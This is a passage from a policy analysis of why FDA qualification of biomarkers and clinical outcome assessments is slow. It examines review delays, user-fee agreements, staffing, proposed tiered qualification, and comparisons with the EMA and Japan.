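The public-good problem becomes much worse when the requestor needs new trials. If SABRE had needed even one new fracture trial, at $500 million, it would have cost more than the $400 million one company stood to save, so no company would have paid for it alone, even with success guaranteed. One trial also would not have been enough evidence.

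Companies do pay when they own something that qualification would help them sell. Two of the five surrogate projects have private sponsors. Both projects are for measures of liver stiffness, and each sponsor owns the technology that takes the measurement. PathAI was in a similar position with its software. These cases are some of the best evidence that incentives matter, but owning the technology also makes it easier to collect the data needed for qualification, so the two explanations overlap here too.

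### How much use have qualified COAs been?

Qualifying a COA has brought little reward so far. Yang and colleagues searched the FDA's review documents for the seven COAs qualified by October 2024 and found three of them, in the reviews of 11 medicines. All were used as secondary or exploratory endpoints rather than as the primary endpoint, the main result used to judge whether a trial succeeded. Only the KCCQ appeared in drug labels, the official information where a company can state a drug's benefits.

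| Medicine | Year | Qualified COA | Role | Timing | In the label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacubitril/valsartan | 2015 | KCCQ | Exploratory | Before qualification | No |
| Ivabradine | 2015 | KCCQ | Secondary | Before qualification | No |
| Tafamidis meglumine | 2019 | KCCQ | Secondary | Before qualification | Yes |
| Dapagliflozin | 2020 | KCCQ | Secondary | Before qualification | No |
| Vericiguat | 2021 | KCCQ | Exploratory | After qualification | No |
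| Empagliflozin | 2022 | KCCQ | Exploratory | After qualification | No |
| Mavacamten | 2022 | KCCQ | Secondary | After qualification | Yes |
| Sotagliflozin | 2023 | KCCQ | Secondary | After qualification | Yes |
| Glycopyrrolate | 2017 | EXACT | Exploratory | After qualification | No |
| Aclidinium/formoterol | 2019 | EXACT and E-RS | Exploratory | After qualification | No |
| Budesonide/glycopyrrolate/formoterol | 2020 | EXACT | Secondary | After qualification | No |

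EXACT and E-RS are the two COPD questionnaires. The dates further weaken the case for qualification, because four of the 11 medicines used the KCCQ before the FDA qualified it. Three of those four used it as a secondary endpoint, compared with two of the four that came afterwards, so qualification did not visibly raise the KCCQ's standing.

The wording of the FDA's decisions may be one reason. According to Yang and colleagues, the agency qualified all seven COAs as measures "for exploratory use" and said they needed more development. The passage they quote is from the E-RS letter, so the other six letters may not use exactly the same words. By contrast, the FDA's device center qualified the KCCQ as a possible primary or secondary endpoint in medical device trials.

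While developing aclidinium/formoterol, one company asked the FDA whether it could use a qualified COPD questionnaire as a secondary endpoint. The FDA replied that the questionnaire was better suited to exploratory use, because symptom questionnaires were generally unreliable in patients with moderate to severe disease. Yang and colleagues call the questionnaire EXACT in one place and E-RS in another.

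Yet the labels of all three COPD drugs include results from the St. George's Respiratory Questionnaire, which patients also fill in themselves but the FDA has not qualified through this program. A company could reasonably decide from this that a familiar questionnaire is safer than a qualified one.

None of the four qualified COAs from C-Path, the most successful requestor, appeared in any of the reviews of drugs approved by late 2024. The FDA qualified the four between November 2017 and December 2020, and a company that then added one to a new trial might still have been years from approval. The search also misses drugs that failed and trials still under way. It is fair to conclude that the COAs had brought little reward by 2024, but they may still bring more later.

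### Getting the benefit without the qualification

A drug developer can get what it needs without waiting for qualification. The FDA allowed Entera Bio, a small company, to use bone density before qualifying the measure. Entera's chief executive, Miranda Toledano, told IFP that a trial counting fractures would have been far too expensive for a company of its size.

SABRE had published its main results in 2019 and 2020, so any company could cite them in private talks with the FDA before the qualification came through. Entera did nothing wrong by asking, and patients may get a drug sooner. But a company that expects to win the same permission privately has less reason to help pay for a public decision.

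Qualification still has value for companies that cannot count on such a deal. Alan Ezekowitz, a physician who advises a venture capital firm, told IFP before the decision that qualifying bone density would change how investors saw osteoporosis. Investors deciding whether to back a new company can rely on a public rule, but not on permission the FDA gave another company.

### Is the slowness a fault?

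Some of the delay probably means the FDA's standard for evidence is working. Most candidate biomarkers are not good enough to support decisions about drugs, and the FDA should refuse them or wait for better evidence. If the agency had accepted bone density quickly in the 1980s, a company might have sold fluoride as a treatment for fractures. Requestors who discover during the plan stage that their biomarker predicts little are right to stop, even though their projects then stay in the database for years and look delayed.

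This defense works better when the FDA refuses a request than when it says nothing, because a refusal comes with reasons the requestor can act on. A requestor who doesn't know what evidence would be enough can waste years on the wrong study. The drug industry was complaining about this before the Cures Act. *Industry perspectives on biomarker qualification* (Lavezzari and Womack, 2015) reported a survey by the two main US trade groups for drug and biotechnology companies, and concluded that early agreement on the standard of evidence was a key factor in getting biomarkers qualified.

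Developers have continued to complain about the process since the reform. AgencyIQ reports that Michael Montalto, formerly PathAI's chief scientific officer, told a meeting in February 2026 that developers did not really understand what the FDA would accept as validation. He also blamed the program's lack of dedicated resources for the long gaps between stages. Pink Sheet's *Tiered, Risk-Based Approach Could Increase US FDA Biomarker Qualification Utility* reports that members of the working group behind the 2026 white paper from Friends of Cancer Research object to the single decision at the end of the process. These critics would all benefit from an easier process, but their complaint is specific, so some of the 32 months recorded as the requestor's time may be the FDA's responsibility.

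The public dates show roughly how long a requestor spent preparing a plan and how long the FDA spent reviewing it, though resubmissions introduce some errors. They do not show whether a review took long because the submission was poor or because the FDA was slow to check a good one. Determining that would require a log of every exchange, such as the one PathAI gave to European regulators. The dates also do not show whether a requestor with an accepted letter is running a study, looking for money, waiting for advice or doing nothing.

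The FDA already asks for some of the missing information. Under the revised outline, a requestor's letter of intent has to estimate how long each step will take, give projected completion dates, and name anything outside the requestor's control that could delay the work, such as another group's study. The FDA asks for a similar timeline in the plan. However, it publicly posts only the executive summary of each submission, and it doesn't include the timeline in its recommended contents for that summary. If the agency posted the timelines, outsiders could at least see which projects had fallen behind their own schedules and what they had been waiting for.

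## How much of the delay comes from FDA staffing, funding and procedure?

Late FDA reviews probably add one to two years to a biomarker project that reaches qualification. The median review times for the letter of intent and the qualification plan total 20 months, compared with a target of nine. At the last stage, the reviews of hip bone density and GLDH, the liver enzyme, each ran about a year late. Two years is a high estimate of the FDA's share, because requestors caused some of the delays and the 20 months include time before the FDA's review clock starts.

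The most likely reason for the overruns is that qualification depends on experts who also review drug applications, and drug companies pay for deadlines on those applications. The 2025 layoffs probably made the problem worse, but most of the late reviews came before them.

### Why drug applications come first

The FDA's qualification offices manage each request, but many of the doctors, statisticians and toxicologists who judge it work elsewhere in the agency. Their main job is to review companies' drugs, and the fee agreements set detailed deadlines for that work.

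In the PDUFA VII letter, the FDA promised to hold 90% of most types of formal meetings with companies on time. A company whose drug program has stalled should get a meeting within 30 days of asking, and a company with general questions should get one within 75 days. The FDA also has to answer 90% of meeting requests within two or three weeks and send out 90% of the minutes within 30 days. If it misses these goals, it has to explain why to the companies that pay the fees. It has made those companies no promise to finish qualification reviews on time.

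A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose the reviewers in one division have H hours a month, fee-backed work takes F of those hours, and the division loses a share c of its staff. The time left for everything else, including qualification, is

time left = H × (1 − c) − F

If an FDA division has 1,000 staff hours and fee-backed work takes 900 of them, 100 are left for qualification. Losing 5% of its staff would leave the division with 950 hours, and since the fee-backed work would still take 900, the time for qualification would be halved to 50. Managers would probably spread the loss more evenly, but work without a deadline is still likely to be delayed most. Such work can also be slow in a fully staffed division if fee-backed work takes nearly all the hours.

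The FDA (2025) told patient and consumer groups on December 5, 2025 that qualification reviews are delayed when staff shortages make experts in the divisions unavailable. Six days later, the FDA (2025) told drug companies that it was short of resources because it had lost staff and taken on more duties, many of which competed with its user-fee commitments. That remark was about work on rare diseases, but qualification competes with the same work for reviewers' time. Friends of Cancer Research also reports that the FDA has acknowledged that competing priorities affect biomarker reviews.

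Under the same fee agreement, a company that wants to use a new surrogate endpoint can ask to meet with the FDA's reviewers, subject to the 75-day limit. The company gets advice about its own drug rather than a public decision, but in less time than the FDA usually takes to answer a letter of intent. The FDA (2025) told industry negotiators in December that it had received few requests for these meetings, so they can't have taken much time away from qualification.

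### What the fee agreements provided

The FDA and drug companies once tried to strengthen qualification through user fees. Around the time of the Cures Act, Citeline's *Biomarker Qualification 2.0* predicted that the Act and the coming PDUFA VI agreement would give the FDA new resources to work with outside groups on biomarkers.

In its PDUFA VI letter, for fiscal years 2018 to 2022, the FDA promised to expand its capacity to review biomarkers, try out ways of using outside experts, and publish guidance on standards of evidence. But it put its review targets in the separate 2020 guidance, which is not binding. The FDA also had to divide its new effort between qualification and other initiatives. Its *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Performance Reports* for those years mention patient-focused drug development, benefit-risk assessment and computer modeling.

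This history seems to conflict with the common complaint that the program has no fee money, which Michael Montalto, formerly of PathAI, repeated to Pink Sheet. Both accounts could be true if the FDA used the PDUFA VI money to raise its general capacity without reserving any for qualification. It is unclear how much of the promised capacity the program received, or for how long.

PDUFA VII, which covers 2023 to 2027, kept some wording on drug development tools and the special meetings on surrogate endpoints. More importantly, it added the Rare Disease Endpoint Advancement (RDEA) pilot, which lets a company developing a drug for a rare disease apply to discuss a new endpoint with the FDA in up to four meetings. The FDA limits the number of participants so that each gets proper attention, and assigns fee-funded specialists to the work.

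RDEA meets part of the same need as qualification, though it did not formally replace it, and it has the specialists and schedule that qualification lacks. But it serves individual drug programs, and participants at the December 5 meeting expressed interest in extending this kind of process to groups without a drug of their own. The FDA can present endpoints from the pilot as public case studies, which other developers can learn from but can't rely on as decisions.

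### What happened to qualification in PDUFA VIII

The FDA and industry negotiated PDUFA VIII, which would cover 2028 to 2032, from late 2025 into the spring of 2026, but spent little time on qualification. On December 4, FDA negotiators described qualification as an established program and asked whether industry wanted to remove the wording on it from the commitment letter. The next day, several patient and research groups urged the FDA to fund the program with user fees. Industry presented its own wording on January 6, and the FDA accepted it two days later and ended discussion of the topic (FDA, 2026).

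Pink Sheet suggested that month that the new wording could help with the program's shortage of money and expertise. The proposed letter, published in August 2026, contains little to suggest that it will. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), the FDA will build lessons from earlier work on biomarker qualification and several other programs into routine review. Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026) also describes a public meeting, due by the end of fiscal 2028, on how to communicate the use of such tools, followed by a summary report.

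Neither law firm mentions a review deadline or dedicated money for qualification, nor does *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026). All three are summaries and could have left out a minor provision, but they are unlikely to have all omitted a new set of binding deadlines.

The RDEA pilot did better under the proposal, which continues it through fiscal 2029 and then makes it a type of ordinary formal meeting. Industry had pushed for the move to formal meetings because the pilot has few places. The FDA objected that companies had no dedicated experts to help them develop endpoints before the pilot, and that they might not get the same help through ordinary review. The FDA's warning is fair, and qualification requestors already work under the conditions it described.

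Under the agreement, the FDA would also reserve enough money to restaff the fee-funded drug review program to about its fiscal 2025 level. The program's base revenue would fall by $48.3 million, mainly through administrative savings. In April, the FDA (2026) did not include qualification among its hiring priorities, which were review work, computer modeling, rare diseases, manufacturing facilities and Sentinel, its drug safety monitoring system.

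Restaffing could still help, because the shortage of experts is in the review divisions. But new reviewers would have the same deadlines tied to user fees. Qualification reviews were also running late before fiscal 2025 began, so restoring that year's staffing would not be enough to end the delays.

None of this is final, since the FDA has until January 15, 2027 to send its recommendations to Congress. The current agreement expires that September, and Congress could add money or deadlines for qualification when it renews the law. Representative Diana DeGette, who co-wrote the Cures Act, has called on Congress to do so.

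### Did the layoffs cause the delays?

In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs but said the cuts would spare drug reviewers. There seems to be no public headcount for the qualification offices before or after the cuts, so outsiders cannot tell how many people the program lost. However, the FDA's remarks in December 2025 suggest that the divisions were short of experts, whether because of layoffs, resignations or vacancies it could not fill.

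Experts interviewed for BioSpace's *Calls for Leadership Stability and Rare Disease Follow-Through at FDA in 2026* agreed that 2025 was a catastrophic year for the agency's workforce. Pink Sheet reports that, because of the workforce losses, former FDA official Janet Woodcock thinks companies, patient groups and professional societies will have to lead biomarker development for the next few years.

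The dates rule out the layoffs as the main cause of the delays:

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| FDA takes 11 months to respond to PathAI's third draft plan | March 2022 to early 2023 |
| Yang and colleagues stop collecting data, with 28 of 60 COA reviews late | October 2024 |
| FDA misses its target date for hip bone density | January 2025 |
| Government announces FDA layoffs | March 2025 |
| FDA qualifies three biomarkers in six weeks | November and December 2025 |

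Reviews of biomarker letters also seem to have slowed after November 2020, more than four years before the cuts. The FDA was worried about resources even before the program became law. John Stone, who worked on the Cures Act as a congressional staffer, told Pink Sheet that early versions included a second, confidential pathway, which drug companies preferred but the FDA opposed because of the resources it would need.

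The layoffs may still have slowed reviews, even though the FDA made three qualifications in late 2025. It had held the packages for GLDH and bone density since 2023, so much of the work was probably done by the time the cuts came. With a full staff, it might have finished earlier in the year. The reviews most likely to have been slowed are those that were open in 2025 and continued into 2026, such as the one for the rheumatoid arthritis fatigue questionnaire.

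For COAs, a rush of submissions may explain some of the earlier delays. The yearly counts from Reasner and colleagues, including updates, meeting requests and withdrawals, add up as follows:

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All COA submissions and requests | 41 | 60 | 45 | 17 | 33 | 32 | 20 |
| Full qualification packages | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

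Submissions peaked in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the FDA also had vaccines and treatments to review. After 2022, the program received less than a third as many, yet the arthritis questionnaire, whose package the FDA found reviewable in December 2023, waited more than two years for a decision. This suggests that the backlog from the peak year was not the only problem. Packages take far more work than letters, and four of the 11 packages arrived in 2023, so the workload fell less than the number of submissions. Still, a program with enough people should be able to handle four packages in a year.

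The FDA's leadership changes in 2026 came too late to explain any of the published review times. Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, reports that Commissioner Marty Makary resigned and Kyle Diamantas took over temporarily in May. The White House withdrew a nominee for the permanent job in November, and at the end of that month Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. named Sara Brenner the next acting commissioner.

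A vacancy in the commissioner's post is more likely to delay reform than the qualification of any one tool, because the commissioner doesn't decide individual qualifications. Someone has to tell the review divisions to make qualification a priority, and an acting commissioner who may soon leave is in a weak position to do that.

### Too many people in one review

Some of the delay comes from how the FDA organizes the work. A qualification review team can draw on more than half a dozen groups across the agency, and each added group makes the team harder to bring together.

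Suppose the team needs n experts at the same meeting, and each has a chance p of being free in any given week. If their schedules are independent, then

chance that all are free = pⁿ

average wait = 1 ÷ pⁿ weeks

If each expert is free 70% of the time, three of them can meet after about three weeks on average, and six can meet after about eight and a half. If staff losses reduce that 70% to 60%, the average wait for six experts rises to about 21 weeks. This exaggerates the problem, because people can book ahead and send a colleague. But it shows how a shortage that only inconveniences a small team can stall a large one. In January 2026, FDA negotiators raised the same concern about meetings between companies and several divisions at once. They said these meetings would need more experts and could make the agency miss its scheduling goals.

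Tools that use software can also be passed between two FDA centers. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official who worked on AI policy in the drug center, told Pink Sheet that submissions with AI components may go to the device center, which eventually sends them back. She also said the drug center often lacks the mix of expertise needed to assess them.

Each information request adds time, because the FDA has to write its questions, wait for the answers and read them. C-Path answered five requests about the arthritis questionnaire in 2025. If each round took two months and the FDA sent the requests one after another, all five would take ten months, which is the whole target for the final review. If it asked everything at once, the same questions might take two or three months. Reviewers can't always combine requests, because one answer may raise the next question, but they can when the requests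 come from different specialists who read the package at different times.

Friends of Cancer Research wants the FDA to publish its information requests and the replies. Future requestors could then answer the usual questions in advance. Fakhouri said she had repeatedly seen the same errors from different companies, so publication could save both sides time with little extra work. Requestors would first need a way to remove trade secrets, and FDA staff would have to check the documents before posting them.

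### One decision at the end

A requestor passes two checkpoints before the FDA's final decision on qualification, but drug developers have nothing they can formally rely on until that decision. For example, a laboratory seeking to qualify a protein as a surrogate endpoint might prove after three years that its test measures the protein accurately, and after five that the protein helps identify high-risk patients. Neither result would give it a qualified tool. The FDA can issue a letter of support for a promising biomarker, but this is not formal acceptance.

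The single decision probably doesn't make any one review much slower, but it makes delays more expensive because the requestor has to pay for all the work before anyone benefits. It also relies on one organization to see the whole project through. Rasika Kalamegham of Genentech, a member of the working group behind Friends of Cancer Research's 2026 white paper, told Pink Sheet that this rarely happens. The companies that build a test are usually different from the clinical experts who can show what its results mean for patients.

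The working group proposes four levels of recognition instead:

| Tier | What the requestor has to show | What drug developers could use it for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool validation | The test or device measures the biomarker accurately and repeatably | Collecting data in trials |
| 2. Exploratory recognition | The biomarker is biologically plausible and has some early clinical support | Exploratory analyses |
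| 3. Development qualification | The biomarker is associated with the outcome of interest | Lower-risk uses, such as choosing patients, in many drug programs; higher-risk uses only in specific ones |
| 4. Full qualification | Strong evidence for a defined context of use | All drug programs within that context, including as a surrogate endpoint |

A requestor could start at whichever tier its evidence supported, stop there, or apply directly for the fourth. PathAI, for example, could have applied for tier 1 once it had shown that its software scored biopsies accurately. Other companies could then have used the software to collect data while PathAI and the FDA settled the remaining questions.

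The group also wants the FDA to make it easier to extend a qualified biomarker to a related disease. The requestor may now have to repeat much of the process. Under the proposal, the requestor could list in advance the extensions it expected to request and the evidence each would need. Medical device makers can already plan product changes in a similar way.

Under the more modest recommendations, the FDA would give requestors regular updates with reasons for any delay, and show them a draft decision so that they could correct mistakes before it became final. It would also train reviewers to accept a qualified biomarker without reopening the evidence. The FDA already has the authority to do all of this. According to the white paper, Congress would have to authorize any new user fee and amend section 507 to create the tiers, because the law defines qualification as a single decision.

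### The case against tiers

The main objection to tiers is that they could lower the standard of evidence. The working group wants a biomarker to count as ready for tier 3 once it has supported one company's accelerated approval. But a company that wins accelerated approval usually still has to confirm that its drug helps patients. If the FDA gave the biomarker official status before that confirmation, other companies might base trials on a biomarker that turns out not to predict whether a drug helps patients.

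Bone density, for example, might have qualified for tier 3 in the 1980s, before the fluoride trial. The white paper restricts the riskier tier 3 uses to specific drug programs. This would limit the harm from a mistaken qualification, but it would also remove much of the benefit, since companies can already get a biomarker accepted for a specific program.

Some participants in the FDA's December 5 meeting wanted stricter rules. They asked for independent advisory committees, confirmatory trials of any drug approved on a qualified biomarker, and monitoring of whether qualified biomarkers predict how patients do. FDA staff replied that they consult individual outside experts when necessary and can rescind a qualification, though they have never needed to. The absence of rescissions is only mildly reassuring, because the FDA had qualified few biomarkers by then and had not yet qualified a surrogate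 endpoint through the program.

Tiers could also make the queue longer. A requestor that now gets three reviews could ask for four, and the same few experts would have to do them all. The working group expects tool validation to be quick, which is plausible for a blood test but less so for software like AIM-NASH. Without more staff, making it easier to enter at the lowest tier could slow the projects closest to qualification.

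Perhaps the best evidence against the idea is that companies made little use of the first seven COAs the FDA qualified. Those were qualified for exploratory use, which is close to what tier 2 would offer. Partial recognition may be worth more for a laboratory test than for a questionnaire, but the working group gives no example of a company that would have changed its plans because of it.

### The case for and against user fees

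Fee funding would address the cause of the delays more directly than tiers would. If the FDA had to give companies a decision on 90% of qualification packages within ten months, its managers would have a reason to let their experts do the work. Collecting fees from the whole industry would also avoid the problem that no single company wants to pay for a tool its competitors can use for free.

Paying fees would give companies more influence, because the FDA negotiates fee agreements with industry and hears from patient and consumer groups in separate meetings. Companies that wanted easier surrogate endpoints would help set the terms on which the FDA judged those endpoints. Critics at the December 5 meeting were already worried about industry influence on qualification. Congress could avoid this by funding the program from general tax revenue, which the white paper also suggests, but it would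 have to renew the funding every year.

To meet a deadline, the FDA could also refuse a borderline package in month ten when two more months of questions would have settled the matter. Or it could spend longer deciding whether a package is reviewable, because the clock doesn't start until it decides. Any fee agreement would need to start the clock when the requestor submits, or at least limit how long the reviewability decision can take.

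Drug companies do not seem to have made this a priority. Two members of the white paper's working group, Rob Berlin of the drug company Vertex and Steve Berman of the trade group BIO, also represented industry at the negotiating session where the FDA accepted the new wording on qualification. In a dispute about FDA meetings at that session, industry said it had already provided enough staff and money over the life of the fee program. Industry's two main trade groups have since endorsed an agreement with no apparent deadline for qualification. They may have wanted a deadline and traded it for something else, but companies that can get a biomarker accepted privately have less reason to insist on one.

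### What the FDA plans to change

In April 2026, FDA staff listed three "opportunities for improved processes" in the COA program, one for each stage. Their slides describe each in only a few words and give no starting dates, so the details below are partly guesswork.

For letters of intent, they listed a qualification review team. This probably means involving the full range of specialists from the start. A statistician who sees a fatal problem in the letter could save the requestor years of work on a plan. But scarce experts would spend more time on projects that may never get further.

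For qualification plans, they listed "asynchronous review", which presumably means that specialists would read and comment on a plan in their own time. This is the most promising of the three because it deals with the scheduling problem without more staff. In the earlier example, the six experts would not have to wait eight and a half weeks for a time when they could all meet. Somebody would still have to reconcile their comments, or the requestor could receive six sets of questions that contradicted each other.

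The "reviewability limits" listed for full packages could mean a limit on how long the FDA takes to decide whether a package is complete, or on how many times a requestor can try. Either would have helped the bone density package, which spent seven months in the completeness check. But for COAs, the FDA seems to have chosen the wrong stage to limit, because qualification plans have spent far longer in this check than full packages.

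## Have similar qualification programs moved faster?

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) answers developers faster than the FDA does, at least while they are planning their studies. The EMA publishes how long each request takes but not how long whole projects take, so it is hard to tell whether its projects finish sooner. Collecting the evidence takes years in Europe too. Some of the slowness therefore comes from qualification itself, and some from how the FDA runs it.

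| Program | Legal basis | Fee | Review deadlines | Tools qualified | Typical duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA biomarkers and COAs | Section 507 (2016) | None | 3, 6 and 10 months | 21 from 2007 to July 2026 | About 6 years for six COAs |
| FDA ISTAND | Section 507; permanent since July 2025 | None | 3, 6 and 10 months | None by July 2026 | No completed projects |
| FDA device tools | FDA guidance (2017, revised 2023) | None | Not known | 21 by July 2026 | Not known |
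| EMA novel methodologies | Article 57 of Regulation 726/2004; began in 2008 | €98,400 per request since January 2025 | 100 days for advice, 220 for an opinion | 27 opinions by April 2023 | 170 days for advice, 196 for an opinion |
| Japanese grant projects | No dedicated process | None; the government funds the developer | None | Guidance from 2 of 4 projects studied | 4 and 6 years |

### How Europe does it

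The EMA qualifies more kinds of tools than the FDA's biomarker and COA programs do, including patient registries, statistical methods and laboratory alternatives to animal tests. It has no equivalent of section 507. EMA's *Qualification of novel methodologies (QoNM) for medicinal product development* (2026) gives as its legal basis an article that lets the agency offer scientific advice.

Developers that still need evidence ask the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for qualification advice, a confidential letter about what to study next. Developers can skip this step and request a qualification opinion, the European equivalent of FDA qualification, if they already have the evidence. The EMA may also offer a public letter of support for a promising tool it can't qualify yet.

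The developer submits its file 60 days before the procedure starts, which gives staff time to check it and appoint at least five experts. In the first 30 days, two coordinators write independent reports, and the team draws up a list of issues. The team meets the developer around day 60. Advice is due by day 100. For an opinion, the EMA's medicines committee adopts a draft around day 130, invites public comments for six weeks, and adopts the final version around day 220. Developers can ask to stop the clock while they answer questions, and the EMA can take longer to review a large file.

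If the evidence falls short, the developer gets confidential advice instead of an opinion. Europe therefore has almost no public refusals, so its success rate can't be compared with the FDA's. Under the 2026 guidance, the EMA will at least publish each advice request's title, applicant and proposed context of use.

The European Union (2024) set the fee at €98,400 per request from January 2025. Half of the fee pays for the two coordinators. A follow-up request costs the same as the first, so a developer that requests advice once and then an opinion pays €196,800. EMA's *Fees for human medicines* allows reductions for some developers.

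### Where Europe is faster

EMA's *European Medicines Agency multistakeholder workshop on Qualification of Novel Methodologies* (2023) has the best European figures. The agency had completed 208 procedures since 2008, with 27 published opinions and 39 letters of support. Of the 72 procedures it timed, all requested between 2019 and 2022, the 66 for advice took an average of 170 days and the six for an opinion took an average of 196 days.

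These averages need adjusting before anyone compares them with the FDA's. They probably exclude the 60 days before the procedure starts. The average for opinions also seems to stop at the draft, because the minimum that the EMA gives is 130 days, exactly when the committee is due to adopt a draft under the current schedule. The final opinion would come about 90 days later. With these additions, advice takes

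170 + 60 = 230 days, or about 8 months

and a final opinion takes

196 + 90 + 60 = 346 days, or about 11 months.

Advice in Europe serves roughly the same purpose as the FDA's first two reviews, in which the agency comments on an idea and then on a plan. Those reviews take about 15 months for COAs, including the reviewability assessments, and 20 months for biomarkers. Europe takes about half as long, but a developer that needs advice twice would lose most of that advantage.

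The gap is smaller for reviews of completed evidence. The FDA's final review of a COA averaged 12.5 months, close to the European average of 11. The FDA took much longer to review its two recent biomarker packages, about 23 months for GLDH and 28 for hip bone density. But the European average covers only six opinions, which may all have been easier than deciding whether a bone scan can replace fractures as a trial endpoint.

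The EMA also runs late. It needed extra time to agree on and publish the draft in up to 84% of cases, and up to 48% of applicants needed more than one meeting cycle to deal with the questions. Most of the 12 developers who answered a survey complained that the agency was unclear about when it would finish and publish an opinion.

The EMA probably gives faster advice partly because of its meeting calendar. Its Scientific Advice Working Party considers qualification requests at meetings whose dates the agency publishes a year at a time. According to EMA's *Annual activity report 2025*, the agency received 780 requests for scientific advice that year and only 11 for qualification. Qualification requests therefore follow a routine that the agency already has to maintain for drug companies. At the FDA, the same kind of expert has to fit qualification around drug reviews.

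The fee may also help, because it pays for the coordinators' work on that request. Its effect is hard to separate from that of a falling workload. Qualification requests fell from 21 in 2022 to 18 in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. The fall began before the current fee applied, so the fee cannot fully explain the drop in requests.

### Europe's missing years

The European averages measure individual procedures, and a project can involve several. For example, a consortium might get advice in 2016, run a four-year study, get more advice in 2021 and receive an opinion in 2024. If each request took six months, the project would add three six-month procedures to the EMA's average, even though it took eight years. The FDA's six-year figure for COAs includes the years between submissions, so it isn't directly comparable with Europe's 196 days.

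There is good evidence that those years are long in Europe too. Participants at the EMA's 2023 workshop said that large public-private consortia find it very hard to reach qualification before their funding runs out after five or six years. Developers often underestimate how much evidence they need and find out only when regulators assess their work. An analysis presented at the workshop found that 70% of early meetings about biomarkers between 2008 and 2020 led to no later request for qualification or scientific advice. This looks a lot like the FDA program, where some projects have an accepted letter of intent but no qualification plan.

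European applicants also make the same mistakes as American ones. *Identifying and overcoming challenges in the EMA's qualification of novel methodologies* (2024), by researchers who worked at the EMA, examined all 43 procedures assessed in 2021 and 2022. In nearly 90% of them, the agency required a change to the proposed context of use, usually because it was too vague or too long. Almost half had problems with the validation strategy. The difference may be when the regulators settle the wording. The FDA won't start its review clock until a submission has a single context of use, while the EMA often settles the context during the procedure.

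By April 2023 the EMA had issued 27 opinions, and the FDA had qualified 15 biomarkers and COAs. These totals are not directly comparable, because the EMA's includes registries and statistical methods that the FDA's two programs would not take, and it can count the same tool more than once. The EMA has issued at least two opinions on a measure of how fast boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy walk, recorded by a wearable sensor. The applicant wanted it accepted as a primary endpoint. The EMA first accepted it only as a secondary endpoint, then as a primary one in July 2023, after reviewing more evidence.

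It is also unclear whether drug developers use the European tools more. The 2024 review searched a trial registry for tools with recent opinions and found few trials. The search returned eight trials for a Huntington's disease registry, but only two used the qualified method. Low numbers were likely because the search came soon after the opinions. According to *Future-proofing Qualification of Novel Methodologies (QoNM)* (2026), EMA was still looking into whether it could monitor how often evidence from qualified tools informs its decisions.

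### AIM-NASH on both sides of the Atlantic

AIM-NASH, the software that helps score liver biopsies, seems at first to show that Europe qualifies tools far faster than the FDA. PathAI submitted its *EMA Novel Methodology Qualification Briefing Document* on August 24, 2023, and the EMA qualified the tool in 2025, before the FDA did. The European process therefore took 16 to 27 months, compared with five years and seven months at the FDA.

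Most of that difference comes from when PathAI applied. It approached the FDA in 2020 with a proposal, and the EMA three years later with a document of more than 170 pages containing the results of its analytical and clinical validation studies. The European time therefore leaves out the years PathAI spent on that work.

A fairer comparison counts from August 2023 for both agencies. The FDA announced its decision on December 8, 2025, a little over 27 months later, so the EMA was at most about 11 months faster. The EMA's current schedule allows a little over nine months from submission to final opinion, but AIM-NASH took at least 16 months. PathAI was still answering a follow-up list of questions in January 2024.

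One advantage of the European route for PathAI was that the company could present finished evidence in a single request. At the FDA, it first had to get a plan accepted, and it spent more than two years exchanging drafts. Requiring a plan makes sense before a developer has run its studies, since a bad design can waste years, but much less sense once the main study is complete, as PathAI's was before the FDA's decision on the package. However, a developer that skips advice in Europe may learn only at the end that it ran the wrong study.

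PathAI had to make its case to the FDA and EMA separately because the agencies have no formal joint procedure. FDA staff can attend EMA qualification meetings as observers, and the agencies can exchange views under confidentiality agreements, but the applicant has to find the observers and arrange their attendance. Neither agency has much experience with this kind of tool. EMA's *Future-proofing Qualification of Novel Methodologies (QoNM)* (2025), published the same month as the FDA's decision on AIM-NASH, describes the agency's experience with AI-based methods as limited.

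### Japan, where the steps are undefined

Uchijima and Kano (2024), in *International Comparison of Qualification Process for Medical Product Development Tools*, asked whether a defined qualification process helps. The US and Europe have one, but Japan does not. Japan's drug regulator, the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency, offers consultations on biomarkers, but these concern individual submissions and the agency does not have to publish the results. A 2014 comparison by Walker, Brumfield and Compton counted the consultations as a qualification system. Uchijima and Kano rightly object that a private answer to one company is not a qualification. The FDA also gives companies private answers about biomarkers, which are not counted as qualifications.

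A Japanese government program began funding research on evaluation methods in 2012 and put regulators on the project teams. Researchers followed four of its projects and compared them with plasma fibrinogen, the COPD biomarker that the FDA qualified before the Cures Act.

| Project | Start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Durability test for coronary stents (Japan) | Grant in 2012 | Government guidance in 2016 |
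| Quality tests for platelets made from stem cells (Japan) | Grant in 2012 | Government guidance in 2018 |
| Genetic differences in how people process drugs (Japan) | Grant in 2012 | Opinion paper in 2016 |
| Biomarkers for Alzheimer's trials (Japan) | Grant in 2012 | Opinion paper in 2016 |
| Plasma fibrinogen (US) | Letter of intent in 2011 | FDA guidance in 2016 |

Uchijima and Kano conclude that tools progress more smoothly when regulators define the steps. They attribute the stent team's success without defined steps to its unusually good contacts among regulators. The platelet team took two years to get from its grant to its first consultation. Uchijima and Kano found no record that either of the other two teams submitted a proposal for official guidance.

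This is a reasonable account of how developers get lost, but it's weak evidence about speed. The American example is a single success, chosen partly because its developers had published a detailed report. If the researchers had picked an American project at random, they would probably have found one that stalled after its letter of intent, despite going through the same well-defined process. The stent test took a year less than fibrinogen, even counting from its research grant. And the Alzheimer's project may have stopped for lack of evidence, since, according to its own paper, more work was needed on which biomarkers to choose.

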